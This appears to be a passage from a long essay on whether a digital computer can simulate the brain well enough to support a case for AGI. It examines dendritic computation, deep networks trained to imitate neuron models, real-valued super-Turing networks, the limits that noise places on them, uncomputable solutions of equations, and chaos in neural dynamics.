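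The model also needs the density of each type of channel in each part of the cell, which is very hard to measure directly. Hay and colleagues searched for these densities with an evolutionary algorithm. They scored each candidate model on features of real recordings, such as how fast the cell fires under a steady current and how spikes travel back into the dendrites. The search produced a set of acceptable models. Such a model reproduces the typical behaviour of its type of cell, as the replication argument requires, but does not copy a particular neuron.

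A stricter test is to predict the times of individual spikes. Between 2007 and 2009, neuroscientists held public competitions in which they injected a fluctuating current into a living cortical neuron, gave entrants part of the recording, and asked them to predict the spike times in the rest. A neuron doesn't respond identically to the same current twice, so the organisers allowed for this variability when scoring entries. The best models predicted most of the repeatable spikes to within a few milliseconds.

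The winners were simple threshold models with a handful of adjustable numbers, which are much easier to fit than detailed biophysical models. This gives some support to leaving out detail, but the main contest was an easy case. The current went straight into the cell body, so the models didn't have to predict how the dendrites would process thousands of separate inputs.

### What dendrites add

The simplest model of a neuron, the point neuron, multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and produces a spike if the total passes a threshold. The units in most artificial neural networks are variations on this model. A point neuron's output does not depend on where on the cell an input arrives.

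In real pyramidal cells, the effect of a synapse depends on which other synapses are active nearby, largely because of NMDA receptors. An NMDA receptor needs the chemical signal glutamate before it lets current through, and it passes much more current when the membrane around it is already at a raised voltage. Several active synapses close together on one branch therefore strengthen one another and can set off a local NMDA spike that lasts tens of milliseconds. The same synapses scattered over different branches would not do this. Layer 5 cells also have a zone high up the main dendrite that produces calcium spikes, which last longer than ordinary spikes. These can make the cell fire a rapid burst if input to the top of the dendritic tree coincides with a spike at the cell body.

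In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel found that a compact two-layer network could predict how fast a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory) fired across many arrangements of active synapses. In the first layer, each thin branch sums its own inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. In the second, the cell body adds the outputs of the branches and applies a threshold. Suppose a branch responds strongly only when at least three of its synapses are active. Four active synapses on one branch will trigger it, but two on each of two branches will trigger neither. A point neuron with equal weights would receive the same total in both cases. Experiments on slices of rat cortex in 2004 supported this picture, since inputs to the same branch combined nonlinearly and inputs to different branches added linearly.

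In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported a more unusual effect in human neurons. They recorded from dendrites in the upper layers of the cortex, in slices of tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. Some of the dendrites produced calcium spikes that were largest when the input only just reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger. In a computer model, a dendrite with this property could calculate "exclusive or", which means responding only when exactly one of two inputs is active.

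A point neuron can't calculate exclusive or. It needs a threshold above zero to stay silent without input, and each weight must reach that threshold for the neuron to respond to either input alone. The two weights together then exceed the threshold, so the neuron also responds to both inputs. For decades, textbooks used exclusive or as the standard example of a task that requires more than one layer of artificial neurons. If Gidon and colleagues are right, a single human dendrite can do it. This is a good reason not to equate a biological neuron with one unit of an artificial network, but it doesn't show that neurons can do something computers can't, because every digital processor calculates exclusive or.

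### Training a network to imitate a neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to measure how much a cortical neuron differs from a point neuron. They trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a neuron model and looked for a network large enough to do it well. Each network consists of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the network's outputs match the examples. The more layers and units a good match requires, the more complicated the neuron's behaviour appears to be.

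They began with an integrate-and-fire cell, a point neuron whose accumulated input gradually leaks away. It had 80 excitatory synapses, which make a spike more likely, and 20 inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. The artificial network received the arrival times of the input spikes over the previous 80 milliseconds, divided into one-millisecond bins, and had to predict whether the cell would spike in the current bin. After training on 5,000 seconds of simulated activity, a network with a single hidden unit (one unit between the input and the output) was enough for this task.

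The predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The network with a single hidden unit reached 0.9971. Its connection strengths also revealed how quickly the cell's voltage decays, though this information had not been supplied to the network.

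The main target was the layer 5 cell model with 639 compartments. Beniaguev and colleagues placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each dendritic segment and drove them with random spike trains. The total input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each active once per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each active four times per second. The cell fired about once per second.

Networks that had worked for simpler cells did not fit well here; one with a single hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of only 0.9769. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at every moment in time, gave a good fit with seven layers of 128 channels each. It reached an AUC of 0.9911 on input not used in training, explained 94.6 percent of the variance in the voltage at the cell body, and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the biophysical model. The journal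 version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers and reports that the network also performed well on inputs far outside its training data.

Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* describes the match as 99 percent accurate, which could mislead readers. The cell is silent for about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9 percent of the time. A high AUC doesn't mean that the network gets 99 percent of the spikes right either. At the threshold that Beniaguev and colleagues chose, it wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2 percent of the silent milliseconds, or about two false alarms per second for a cell that spikes once per second. Many of these may be harmless, because a prediction that is one millisecond late counts as a false alarm. Beniaguev and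 colleagues therefore also compared the timing of the predicted and actual spikes, and report a close match.

They then removed the NMDA receptors from the cell model, so the conductance of its excitatory synapses no longer depended on voltage, and increased the input to keep the cell firing at about the same rate. One hidden layer of 128 units was now enough, with an AUC of 0.9913 and 95.0 percent of the voltage variance explained. The single hidden unit that matched the integrate-and-fire cell still failed, so the NMDA receptors had accounted for most of the complexity but not all of it. The trained network also gave almost no weight to synapses at the top of the dendritic tree. In this model, distant inputs have little influence on the cell's spikes unless NMDA receptors amplify them.

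A single branch was much simpler to model than the whole tree. A network with four hidden units was enough to model a branch with nine NMDA synapses from a simulated mouse neuron. One of the four units responded most when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. Experimenters had already found that real dendrites are sensitive to this order.

Quanta Magazine reports that it takes about 1,000 artificial units to model one neuron, while a summary from the researchers' own institute, ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, gives 600 to 900. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound, since a much smaller network might exist that their training method failed to find, so neither figure means that a neuron is that many times as complex as an artificial unit. London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between layers and complexity isn't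 obvious, and that he wasn't sure five to eight layers was the final number.

The most important limitation for the question of AGI is that the training target was itself a computer program, so a program was already known to produce the behaviour being learned. The experiment measures the complexity of a model, and no result could have shown whether living neurons are computable. The computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay similarly cautioned in Quanta Magazine that the work compares one model with another. Nobody can yet record every input to a living neuron together with its output, so real cells may do things that the biophysical model misses.

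### Smaller models and later work

In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues introduced the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron and trained it on the same layer 5 data. It accurately matched the cell model with fewer than ten thousand adjustable parameters, while the convolutional network had needed millions.

The saving comes from a design that suits the problem better. A convolutional network has no memory, so every millisecond it must recompute the cell's state from recent input. The ELM neuron carries forward internal values that fade at different speeds, much as membrane charge and NMDA receptor current do. It also combines its inputs in two stages, as Poirazi and her colleagues had proposed. Much of a cortical neuron's apparent depth therefore seems to have come from the kind of network that Beniaguev and colleagues used to measure it.

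*Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons* (Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues, 2024) examined what a neuron gains from its dendrites by comparing a point neuron with a two-layer neuron that had the same number of synapses. The researchers based the response of the two-layer neuron's branches on recordings from pyramidal cells, in which the response rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Each neuron had to learn arbitrary pairings of input patterns with yes-or-no outputs. When half the inputs are active and half the answers are yes, a point neuron with only excitatory synapses can learn at most about one pairing per synapse. The two-layer neuron could learn more pairings, learned faster and tolerated more noise. The size of the gain depended on the thresholds, and the mathematical method may overestimate the maximum number of pairings.

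But more elaborate dendrites don't always help. Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, trained networks of branching neurons to classify images. They compared dendritic trees with 120 compartments in different arrangements, from 120 branches attached directly to the cell body to four successive levels of branching. The deeper trees were no better on clean images, but they held up better on noisy ones if inhibition reduced the effect of excitation, as it does at many real synapses, instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

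These model neurons have no spikes and no realistic flow of current along their branches, so we can learn little from them about how accurate a copy of a real cell must be. But they suggest that dendrites can help a smaller network perform about as well as a larger one. When Safaai and colleagues replaced the densely connected layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with dendritic neurons, the resulting network was smaller and about as accurate as one with retrained conventional layers.

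## Whether continuous values give neurons more power than a digital computer

A program that runs the Hodgkin–Huxley equations stores a neuron's voltage to a limited number of digits, such as −69.8007 mV, and drops the rest. In a real neuron, the voltage can apparently take any value within a range, as can the concentration of calcium in the cell or the strength of a synapse. According to the objection from continuous values, a digital model therefore always leaves something out, however many digits it stores. If thinking depends on the missing digits, no program can match a neuron closely enough for the replication argument to work.

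Rounding a neuron's continuous values discards digits, but the objection works only if there is also reason to believe that those digits let the neuron do things a rounded copy can't.

### The arguments in *The Relativistic Brain*

The fullest version of the objection from a neuroscientist is *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), by Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel. Its subtitle says that a Turing machine cannot simulate the brain. The Nicolelis Lab describes the book as combining mathematical, computational, neurobiological and evolutionary arguments. These are largely independent, and some do not concern computability.

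The neurobiological argument is about the electromagnetic fields that neurons generate. According to Pacífico and Dantas's (2023) review of the book, Cicurel and Nicolelis regard complex brains as part digital and part analog. They consider the fields the analog part and hold that neither the generation of these fields nor their effects are computable. According to a blog summary, *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), they count spikes as the digital part and think that bundles of white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, act as "biological coils" whose fields can alter the neural networks that produce them.

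This argument bears on computability, but a field can be continuous and spread out and still be computable. Electromagnetic fields obey Maxwell's equations, which engineers solve approximately by computer when they design antennas. Neuroscientists calculate the fields around model neurons from the currents in the cells. Experimenters have found that such fields can slightly shift the timing of nearby neurons' spikes, so an accurate model may have to include them.

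The book makes 23 predictions that could falsify its theory, according to Danaylov (2015), in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*. The blog summary gives two of them: that the coils stop working in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and that more complex brains have more white matter. If both proved right, they would be some evidence that fields matter, but a computer model that included the fields could make the same predictions.

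Cicurel and Nicolelis also distinguish ordinary information, measured in bits, from "Gödelian" information, which carries meaning and which they think Turing machines can't handle. That is a claim about computability too, but it relies on ideas about logic and meaning rather than measurements of neurons.

In an interview with Kathleen Miles, Nicolelis said that Church and Turing never meant their thesis to apply to the natural world. He is right, but that doesn't show that the brain is uncomputable. He also described uncomputable functions as things that "cannot be solved analytically", which confuses being uncomputable with having no analytic solution. For instance, no formula gives the solutions of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, but computers can still calculate them.

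Nicolelis argues that evolution was a long series of accidents that would never happen again, so the brain had no blueprint and nobody can reverse-engineer it. But whether a program can reproduce what an organ does now doesn't depend on how the organ came about. The squid's axon also evolved without a blueprint, and Hodgkin and Huxley still found equations that predict its spikes. Nicolelis also told Miles that no algorithm will predict, second by second, what he will search for online tomorrow. This may be true, but it concerns one person's exact future (a token), and AGI requires only the same type of intelligence. According to the blog summary, Cicurel and Nicolelis also claim that information in the brain is inseparable from its matter. If so, a particular brain could be very hard to scan and still be computable.

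### How one number can hold infinitely many answers

Computer scientists have put the objection in a form precise enough to prove theorems about. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied networks with a fixed, finite number of artificial neurons. At each step, every neuron updates its value by this rule:

xᵢ(t+1) = σ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ·uⱼ(t) + cᵢ )

The x's are the neurons' values, the u's are the inputs, and a, b and c are constant weights. The function σ leaves any number between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns anything lower into 0 and anything higher into 1. Inputs and outputs are strings of 0s and 1s, so only the inside of the network is continuous.

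If all the weights are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), such networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. In *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, Siegelmann (2003) reports that a network of 886 neurons can compute everything a Turing machine can. But if even one weight may be any real number, the networks can do more. For any infinite list of yes-or-no questions, some weight lets a network answer all of them, even if no Turing machine can.

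The method is to store the answers in the digits of the weight. Suppose question n is whether the nth computer program eventually stops, which no Turing machine can work out for every n. Write the answers one after another as digits in base 9, with 4 for yes and 2 for no. If the answers begin yes, no, no, yes, the weight begins 0.4224 in base 9, which is about 0.4725 in decimal notation. The network then reads the digits as follows:

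1. It copies the weight into a neuron. Call this neuron's value q.
2. Nine neurons calculate σ(9q), σ(9q − 1) and so on up to σ(9q − 8). Since 9q is about 4.253, the first four of them output 1, the fifth outputs 0.253, and the other four output 0.
3. To read the first digit, the network adds the outputs for 9q − 1, 9q − 3, 9q − 5 and 9q − 7 and doubles the total. This gives 2 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 4, so the first answer is yes.
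4. To remove that digit, it alternately adds and subtracts the nine outputs. This gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 0.253 = 0.253, which is 0.224… in base 9.
5. It repeats the process with the new number, while a few other neurons count the rounds until it reaches the answer it needs.

The code uses only even digits, which leaves gaps between the values q can take. The network therefore never has to distinguish two almost equal numbers.

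Looking up answers this way can be slow, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits and a table with an entry for each would take exponentially long to search. Siegelmann and Sontag save time by storing circuits in the weight instead of answers, with one circuit for each input length. Siegelmann compares the result to a Turing machine with an all-knowing advisor. The advisor gives the machine extra bits, which must be the same for every input of a given length, and the number of bits can't grow faster than a fixed power of that length. Even with these limits, the machine can answer some questions that no ordinary Turing machine can.

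The proof is correct, and a number that encodes the halting problem exists. But the network never computes whether any program stops, because the weight contained all the answers from the start. Copeland describes a similar case in which an ordinary Turing machine starts with the infinitely many digits of two uncomputable numbers on its tape. The machine can add them and print an uncomputable sum. Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) obtain the same extra power from rational weights that change over time, provided that nothing constrains how they change. The uncomputable information then comes from the changes. Balcazar (1997) proved more generally that what these networks can do depends on how much information their weights contain.

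Siegelmann and Sontag also proved a result that favours digital copies. During the first T steps, only the leading binary digits of each weight can affect the output, and the number of these digits is proportional to T. A network that updated every millisecond for 80 years would take about 2.5 trillion steps, so a digital copy with a few trillion bits per weight, or somewhat more, would give the same outputs. This reply has limited force because any finite record of behaviour could be stored in an enormous table. The result shows that some program would match the network for a lifetime, but that program might need to contain answers that nobody could calculate.

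Siegelmann argues that real-valued weights are a reasonable idealisation of nature. She points out that planets move according to the exact values of their masses, whether or not anyone can measure them. She and Sontag were more cautious about brains in their joint paper, conceding that their model might be irrelevant to human cognition "because neurons are often taken to be low-precision devices". But they added that limits on precision might affect only observers, not the system itself.

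### What noise does to the extra power

Noise affects the neuron itself, because ion channels open and close at random and synapses sometimes fail to release their chemicals. If this noise changes a neuron's value in the tenth digit, the neuron can't use an answer stored in the thousandth digit.

Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that a noisy analog network can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. In their model, noise slightly changes every internal value at each step, and the output must be right with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. The result holds for any reasonable kind of noise, however small, even if the network has real-valued weights and unlimited time. It also covers networks of spiking neurons, where the continuous quantity is the timing of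 the spikes.

A finite automaton can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, since that takes only two states. It can't check whether the brackets match in expressions of unlimited length, because it would have to count how many brackets are still open, and the count could exceed its number of states. Noise limits a system with continuous values in the same way, because it blurs each internal state into a spread of possible states. Two states that are very close together have almost the same spread, and therefore almost the same future. Only finitely many spreads can differ enough to produce reliably different answers.

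The limits are tighter with Gaussian noise, whose sizes follow a bell curve. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag proved that a network with this noise can't reliably determine whether a string of arbitrary length begins with 0. Once a string exceeds a certain length, the answer can depend only on its last few symbols. This is because the noise always has some chance of moving the network to a state unrelated to its previous one. If this chance is c per step, the effect of the first symbol is multiplied by at most 1 − c each time. With c at 1 percent, less than 1 percent of the effect is left after 500 steps.

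Real neurons fit the assumption fairly well. *Sub-threshold neuronal activity and the dynamical regime of cerebral cortex* reports recordings from mouse cortex in which the voltage fluctuations between spikes are roughly Gaussian. However, much of this fluctuation is input from other cells rather than noise.

The theorem is consistent with people remembering the first digit of a phone number for years. If many cells and synapses store the same memory, c can be extremely small, and the decay then takes longer than a lifetime. The theorem also doesn't imply that brains are inferior to laptops, since Maass and Orponen treat noisy digital machines as a special case of their model, and any real laptop has a finite memory. The noise theorems do rule out the infinite answer table.

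Noise may even make an analog network behave more like a digital one. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained artificial networks with a small amount of noise. The neurons tended to settle near their maximum or minimum outputs, where noise has less effect. The networks' internal states formed separate clusters that resembled the states of a finite automaton, and the networks moved between these clusters stably and predictably.

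One kind of randomness could in theory preserve some extra power. Siegelmann considers a network with rational weights and a biased coin whose probability of landing heads is an uncomputable real number. By counting heads over many flips, the network can estimate this probability and recover its digits. A synapse that releases its chemical with a certain probability acts like a biased coin, but estimating that probability by counting releases would take far too long. Estimating a probability near one half to within about one part in a million takes 250 billion flips, or almost 800 years at ten flips per second. The synapse's probability would also have to stay exactly the same throughout, and synapses change with use. Siegelmann accepts that richer, continuous noise can reduce a network's power to that of a finite automaton or less.

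### How many voltages a neuron can distinguish

We can roughly calculate how much precision is left after noise. During a spike, a neuron's voltage spans about 120 mV, from −80 to +40 mV. In 2005 Gilad Jacobson and colleagues measured the noise at the cell body of pyramidal neurons in slices of rat cortex. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the fluctuations, was 0.19 mV when they held the cell at −75 mV and 0.54 mV at −55 mV.

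The smaller figure, rounded to 0.2 mV, divides the range into 120 / 0.2 = 600 steps, each as large as the typical fluctuation. Ten binary digits are enough to number them. This count is generous, because noise would often make neighbouring steps indistinguishable. If the steps are four times as large, there are 150 of them, and eight binary digits are enough.

A 64-bit number can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values. Spread evenly over 120 mV, these values would be 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ mV apart, a spacing about 30 million billion times smaller than the noise. Even a single ion changes the voltage by much more than this spacing. If a cell's membrane has a capacitance of 100 picofarads, which is typical of a cortical neuron, one extra sodium ion changes the average voltage across the membrane by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ mV, about 250 billion times the spacing.

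A neuron could gain precision by averaging over time, since random errors partly cancel. But precision improves only with the square root of the number of readings, so the neuron would need about 10³³ independent readings to reach 64-bit precision. At a thousand readings per second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Synapses compare more directly with the weights in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) looked for places in a rat's hippocampus where one axon made two or more synapses on the same dendrite. Such synapses have had the same history of activity, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the cell sets their strength. The sizes were very similar, and Bartol and colleagues estimated that synapses there have about 26 distinguishable strengths,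 or 4.7 bits each. That is more than many neuroscientists had expected, but very little compared with an infinite table. The estimate comes from a small number of synapses and uses size as a stand-in for strength.

Noise levels differ between neurons. *Cellular and Network Mechanisms May Generate Sparse Coding of Sequential Object Encounters* describes unusually "noisy" cells in goldfish and electric fish, whose spontaneous fluctuations could sum to 10–20 mV and often set off spikes. A model of such a cell has to include these fluctuations because they affect when the cell fires.

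Programs can simulate the voltage noise in neurons by making each ion channel open and close at random. *Consequences of Converting Graded to Action Potentials upon Neural Information Coding* measured this noise in several model neurons and found that it was largest when the voltage was highest. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* used a shortcut formula to predict the size of the fluctuations in a model of a hippocampal neuron. The formula worked well for large areas of membrane but failed for spiking cells below about 500 square micrometres, although the simulation still ran in those cases.

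In some systems, small rounding errors grow until the digital copy no longer follows the original. But the noise in a neuron is much larger than these errors and grows in the same way, so computing with more digits would not make the copy follow the original for much longer.

### Where an uncomputable weight would come from

Even without noise, something would have to set the weight to the right value. The philosopher Lokhorst (2000), in *Why I Am Not a Super Turing Machine*, points out that the human genome contains only a finite amount of information, so it can't specify an uncomputable weight. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. Lokhorst concludes that if human brains had some uncomputable power, it would have to come from physics or chemistry in general, so it couldn't be unique to humans.

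One could reply that perhaps only the brain can exploit such a process. Lokhorst compares this reply to Descartes's view that the brain is the only organ in contact with an immaterial soul, since neither explains what makes the brain special.

A better reply is that the genome doesn't set the strength of each synapse. Experience and chance both play a large part. A real number picked completely at random would almost certainly be uncomputable, because most real numbers are. But in 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a machine with access to fair coin flips can't reliably compute any function that an ordinary Turing machine can't. So an uncomputable weight would be useful only if its digits were related to a problem the brain had to solve, and neither the genome nor chance explains how they could be.

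Siegelmann suggests that a brain could learn its weights gradually, setting one more digit at each step. The uncomputable information would then have to be in what the brain learns from and reach the brain through noisy sensory neurons.

Lokhorst also cites the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who argued in 1981 that a sphere with radius R metres and mass M kilograms can contain at most about 2.6 × 10⁴³ × M × R bits. For a brain of 1.4 kilograms with a radius of 7 centimetres, this is about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. The limit comes from black-hole physics and is far too large to matter in neuroscience, but if it is correct, no brain contains a number with infinitely many usable digits.

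It is hard to see how an experiment could show that continuous values give neurons more power than a digital computer. Younger (2017) describes OpticARNN, an optical machine based on Siegelmann's networks, and the tests meant to verify that it can compute more than a Turing machine. But any test produces only finitely many outputs, and some Turing machine produces the same ones. The logician Martin Davis, whom Cooper (2006) quotes in *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*, thinks a usable device that computes what a Turing machine cannot would require a revolutionary new physical theory, and that the limits of measurement would make this theory impossible to verify. Cooper accepts that Davis might be right, but thinks a better understanding of how physical processes compute could change this. Scientists sometimes accept a theory without a decisive measurement because it explains a lot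 simply. Lokhorst allows for this, but says nobody has yet offered such a reason to prefer the real-valued account of the brain.

### Computable equations with uncomputable solutions

Equations might also produce uncomputable values even when all their constants are computable. In 1979, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards constructed a differential equation that has no computable solution, although the rule for its rate of change is computable. This can happen only when an equation has many solutions from the same starting point. If there is only one solution, a program can approximate it as closely as one likes. The rates in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations change smoothly with voltage, which guarantees a single solution for each starting point.

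Their 1981 example uses the wave equation and is the closest thing in mathematics to Cicurel and Nicolelis's claim about fields. The wave is three-dimensional, starts at rest and is symmetrical around a centre, with a starting height of f(r) at distance r. If it travels one unit of distance per unit of time, its height at the centre at time t is f(t) + t·f′(t). The second term contains the slope of the starting wave, which can be uncomputable even if the wave's starting height is computable everywhere.

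One can construct such a wave from the halting problem. For each program n that stops, after s steps, add this ripple to the starting wave:

2⁻ⁿ · 2⁻ˢ · sin(2ˢ(r − 1))

The wave's height is computable, because running the first k programs for k steps gives it to about k binary places, and the remaining ripples together are too small to matter. At r = 1, however, the ripple for program n has height 0 and slope 2⁻ⁿ, however long the program took to stop. The value at the centre at time 1 is therefore the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every program that stops, which no Turing machine can calculate to arbitrary accuracy.

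The example depends on ripples that can be arbitrarily short. If the unit of distance is a metre, the ripple for a program that stops after 40 steps is about 6 trillionths of a metre long, which is smaller than an atom. In 2002 the mathematicians Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed that a Turing machine can compute the wave if it is given the slope of the starting wave as well as its height.

The conditions in neurons are also different. Voltage spreads along a dendrite according to Rall's cable equation, which resembles the equation for heat flow. Fine ripples in temperature soon even out, and Pour-El and Richards proved that the heat equation gives computable results from computable starting conditions. The brain's electromagnetic fields change so slowly that neuroscientists usually ignore wave motion and calculate the field at each moment from the currents at that moment. No known process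 in a neuron meets Pour-El and Richards's conditions, though nobody has proved that none could.

### Analog brains and digital copies

The brain may well be analog even if a digital computer can approximate it. The philosopher Corey Maley calls a representation analog when one quantity represents another by increasing or decreasing with it, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer does with temperature. The representing quantity doesn't have to be continuous. A clock whose second hand jumps once per second is still analog, because the hand's angle increases with the time. Many sensory neurons also fit the definition, because they fire faster as a stimulus gets stronger.

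In 2013, Piccinini and the physicist Sonya Bahar argued that neural signals are neither digital nor analog in the strict sense. Spikes are all-or-nothing, unlike the smoothly varying signals in an analog computer. But they don't form strings of symbols as digits do, and what matters about them is often their rate or timing. If they are right, it is misleading to describe the brain as a digital computer, though a digital computer may still be able to calculate what the brain will do.

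Analog computers don't appear to be more powerful than Turing machines either. The differential analyser, which several universities used in the 1930s, solved equations with rotating shafts and discs. Claude Shannon described an idealised version in 1941, and Pour-El refined it in 1974. In 2007 Olivier Bournez and colleagues proved that the idealised machine, if allowed to approach its answers gradually, can compute the same functions of real numbers over a bounded range as a Turing machine can.

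A vinyl record is also analog, since its groove follows the shape of the sound wave. A digital recording stores that shape as a list of rounded numbers. Once the rounding errors are much smaller than the record's surface noise, the digital version reproduces both the music and the noise.

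## Whether chaos in the brain prevents simulation

The objection from chaos is that brains are chaotic, so a simulated brain would soon stop doing what the original does. A rounding error in the sixteenth digit of a voltage is harmless if it stays that small, but in a chaotic system it grows exponentially. Two copies that start almost identically therefore soon behave differently, even though both follow the same rules. This divergence seems to contradict the premise that a computable model can match each neuron closely enough.

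### How fast errors grow

If two copies start a tiny distance d apart, the distance between them after time t is about d · e^(λt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) defines it as the average exponential rate at which nearby starting states move apart or together. Small errors grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7).

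A 64-bit number on an ordinary computer has about 16 decimal digits, so rounding causes errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ of the number's size. Such an error grows as large as the number itself after ln(10¹⁶), or about 37, Lyapunov times. Each extra digit makes the initial error ten times smaller but adds only ln(10), or about 2.3, Lyapunov times, so a program with twice as many digits could follow the system for only twice as long.

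A simple chaotic rule shows how small differences grow. The rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by 10 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3141592653589793 becomes 0.141592653589793, then 0.41592653589793. Two numbers that at first differ only in the sixteenth digit will differ in the first digit after 15 steps. A program that stores 16 digits has none left after 16 steps, and each extra digit lets it continue for one more step.

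*You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives a physical example of chaos. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks.

Chaos doesn't make a system uncomputable. If its equations are as well behaved as Hodgkin and Huxley's, a Turing machine can calculate any later state from a sufficiently exact starting state, and the number of digits it needs grows only in proportion to the length of time simulated. With a Lyapunov time of 10 milliseconds, simulating a system for a day would take about 3.8 million digits for each stored value. Nobody could measure a brain that precisely, and random noise in the cells would make the extra digits useless.

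### The argument from AI Impacts

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) claim that chaos in the brain makes emulating it on a classical computer "wildly more difficult – or perhaps even impossible". The post introduces their investigation for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They mainly wanted to know whether a superintelligence could predict and manipulate people, but they also apply the argument to AGI.

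AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that for anything a brain does chaotically, a simulation of all its neurons would stop matching the original within about a second. Its companion page, *Chaos in Humans* (2023), gives the evidence. In one experiment on connected neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In scalp recordings during an epileptic seizure, it doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. An error of one part in a thousand becomes as large as the signal after ten doublings, which take 50 to 100 milliseconds at the guinea pig rate and 3 to 5 seconds at the seizure rate. One second is therefore a reasonable rough estimate rather than a measured limit.

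Chaos also depends on circumstances. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times per second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes per second its response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. Scalp recordings don't establish whether the whole brain is chaotic in its normal state, because some kinds of noise look much like chaos. AI Impacts concludes that both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour can occur at every scale.

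Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos prevents modellers from simplifying a neuron in the usual way, by describing it with a few variables and ignoring its molecules. If the neuron is chaotic, they may have to model its proteins, and if a protein amplifies even smaller disturbances, they may have to model atoms. AI Impacts argues that the brain, unlike a computer, has no level of detail that is always free of chaos.

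Finally, they suggest that some human abilities may depend on chaos in the brain, because they think evolution would have removed much of it if it were useless. They offer this as a plausible guess.

### What happens when a neuron adds one spike

Cortical neurons fire irregularly, but this alone isn't evidence of chaos, because stable networks can also fire irregularly, as *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?* (2013) points out. Many models explain the irregularity by a balance in which excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, so small fluctuations determine when a cell fires. *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (2010) found that such networks were robustly chaotic, and attributed this to how its individual model neurons behave. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011), however, used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and found that small enough disturbances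 always died out.

Recordings from living animals give more direct evidence. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues recorded from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They combined the small chance that one synaptic input triggers an extra spike with the number of cells a cortical neuron contacts. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* (Vasquez, Houweling and Tiesinga, 2013) cites their result that one added spike could cause about 28 more in the cells that receive it.

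If each of those spikes had the same effect, there would be 784 extra spikes in the next round and almost 22,000 in the one after. Inhibition prevents this growth, and neurons in this area fire at most a few times per second. But the extra spike can still change which cells fire and when. London and colleagues inferred that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, because so much amplification would disrupt precise patterns of spikes.

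Single cells are much more reliable than this might suggest. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, recorded from ten neurons in slices of rat cortex. They blocked the cells' synapses with drugs and injected the same current repeatedly. When the current was constant for 0.9 seconds, the number of spikes hardly varied, but the standard deviation of their timing grew from about 0.6 milliseconds for the first spike to 31 milliseconds for the last.

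Mainen and Sejnowski then added rapid fluctuations that resembled the input from thousands of synapses, and repeated them exactly on each trial. In each cell's best set of trials, nearly all the spikes now fell into clusters with a standard deviation of less than a millisecond. Sometimes a spike went missing or an extra one appeared, which upset the timing of the next few, but the pattern recovered. Mainen and Sejnowski note that a Hodgkin–Huxley model with a fixed amount of background noise would behave roughly the same way.

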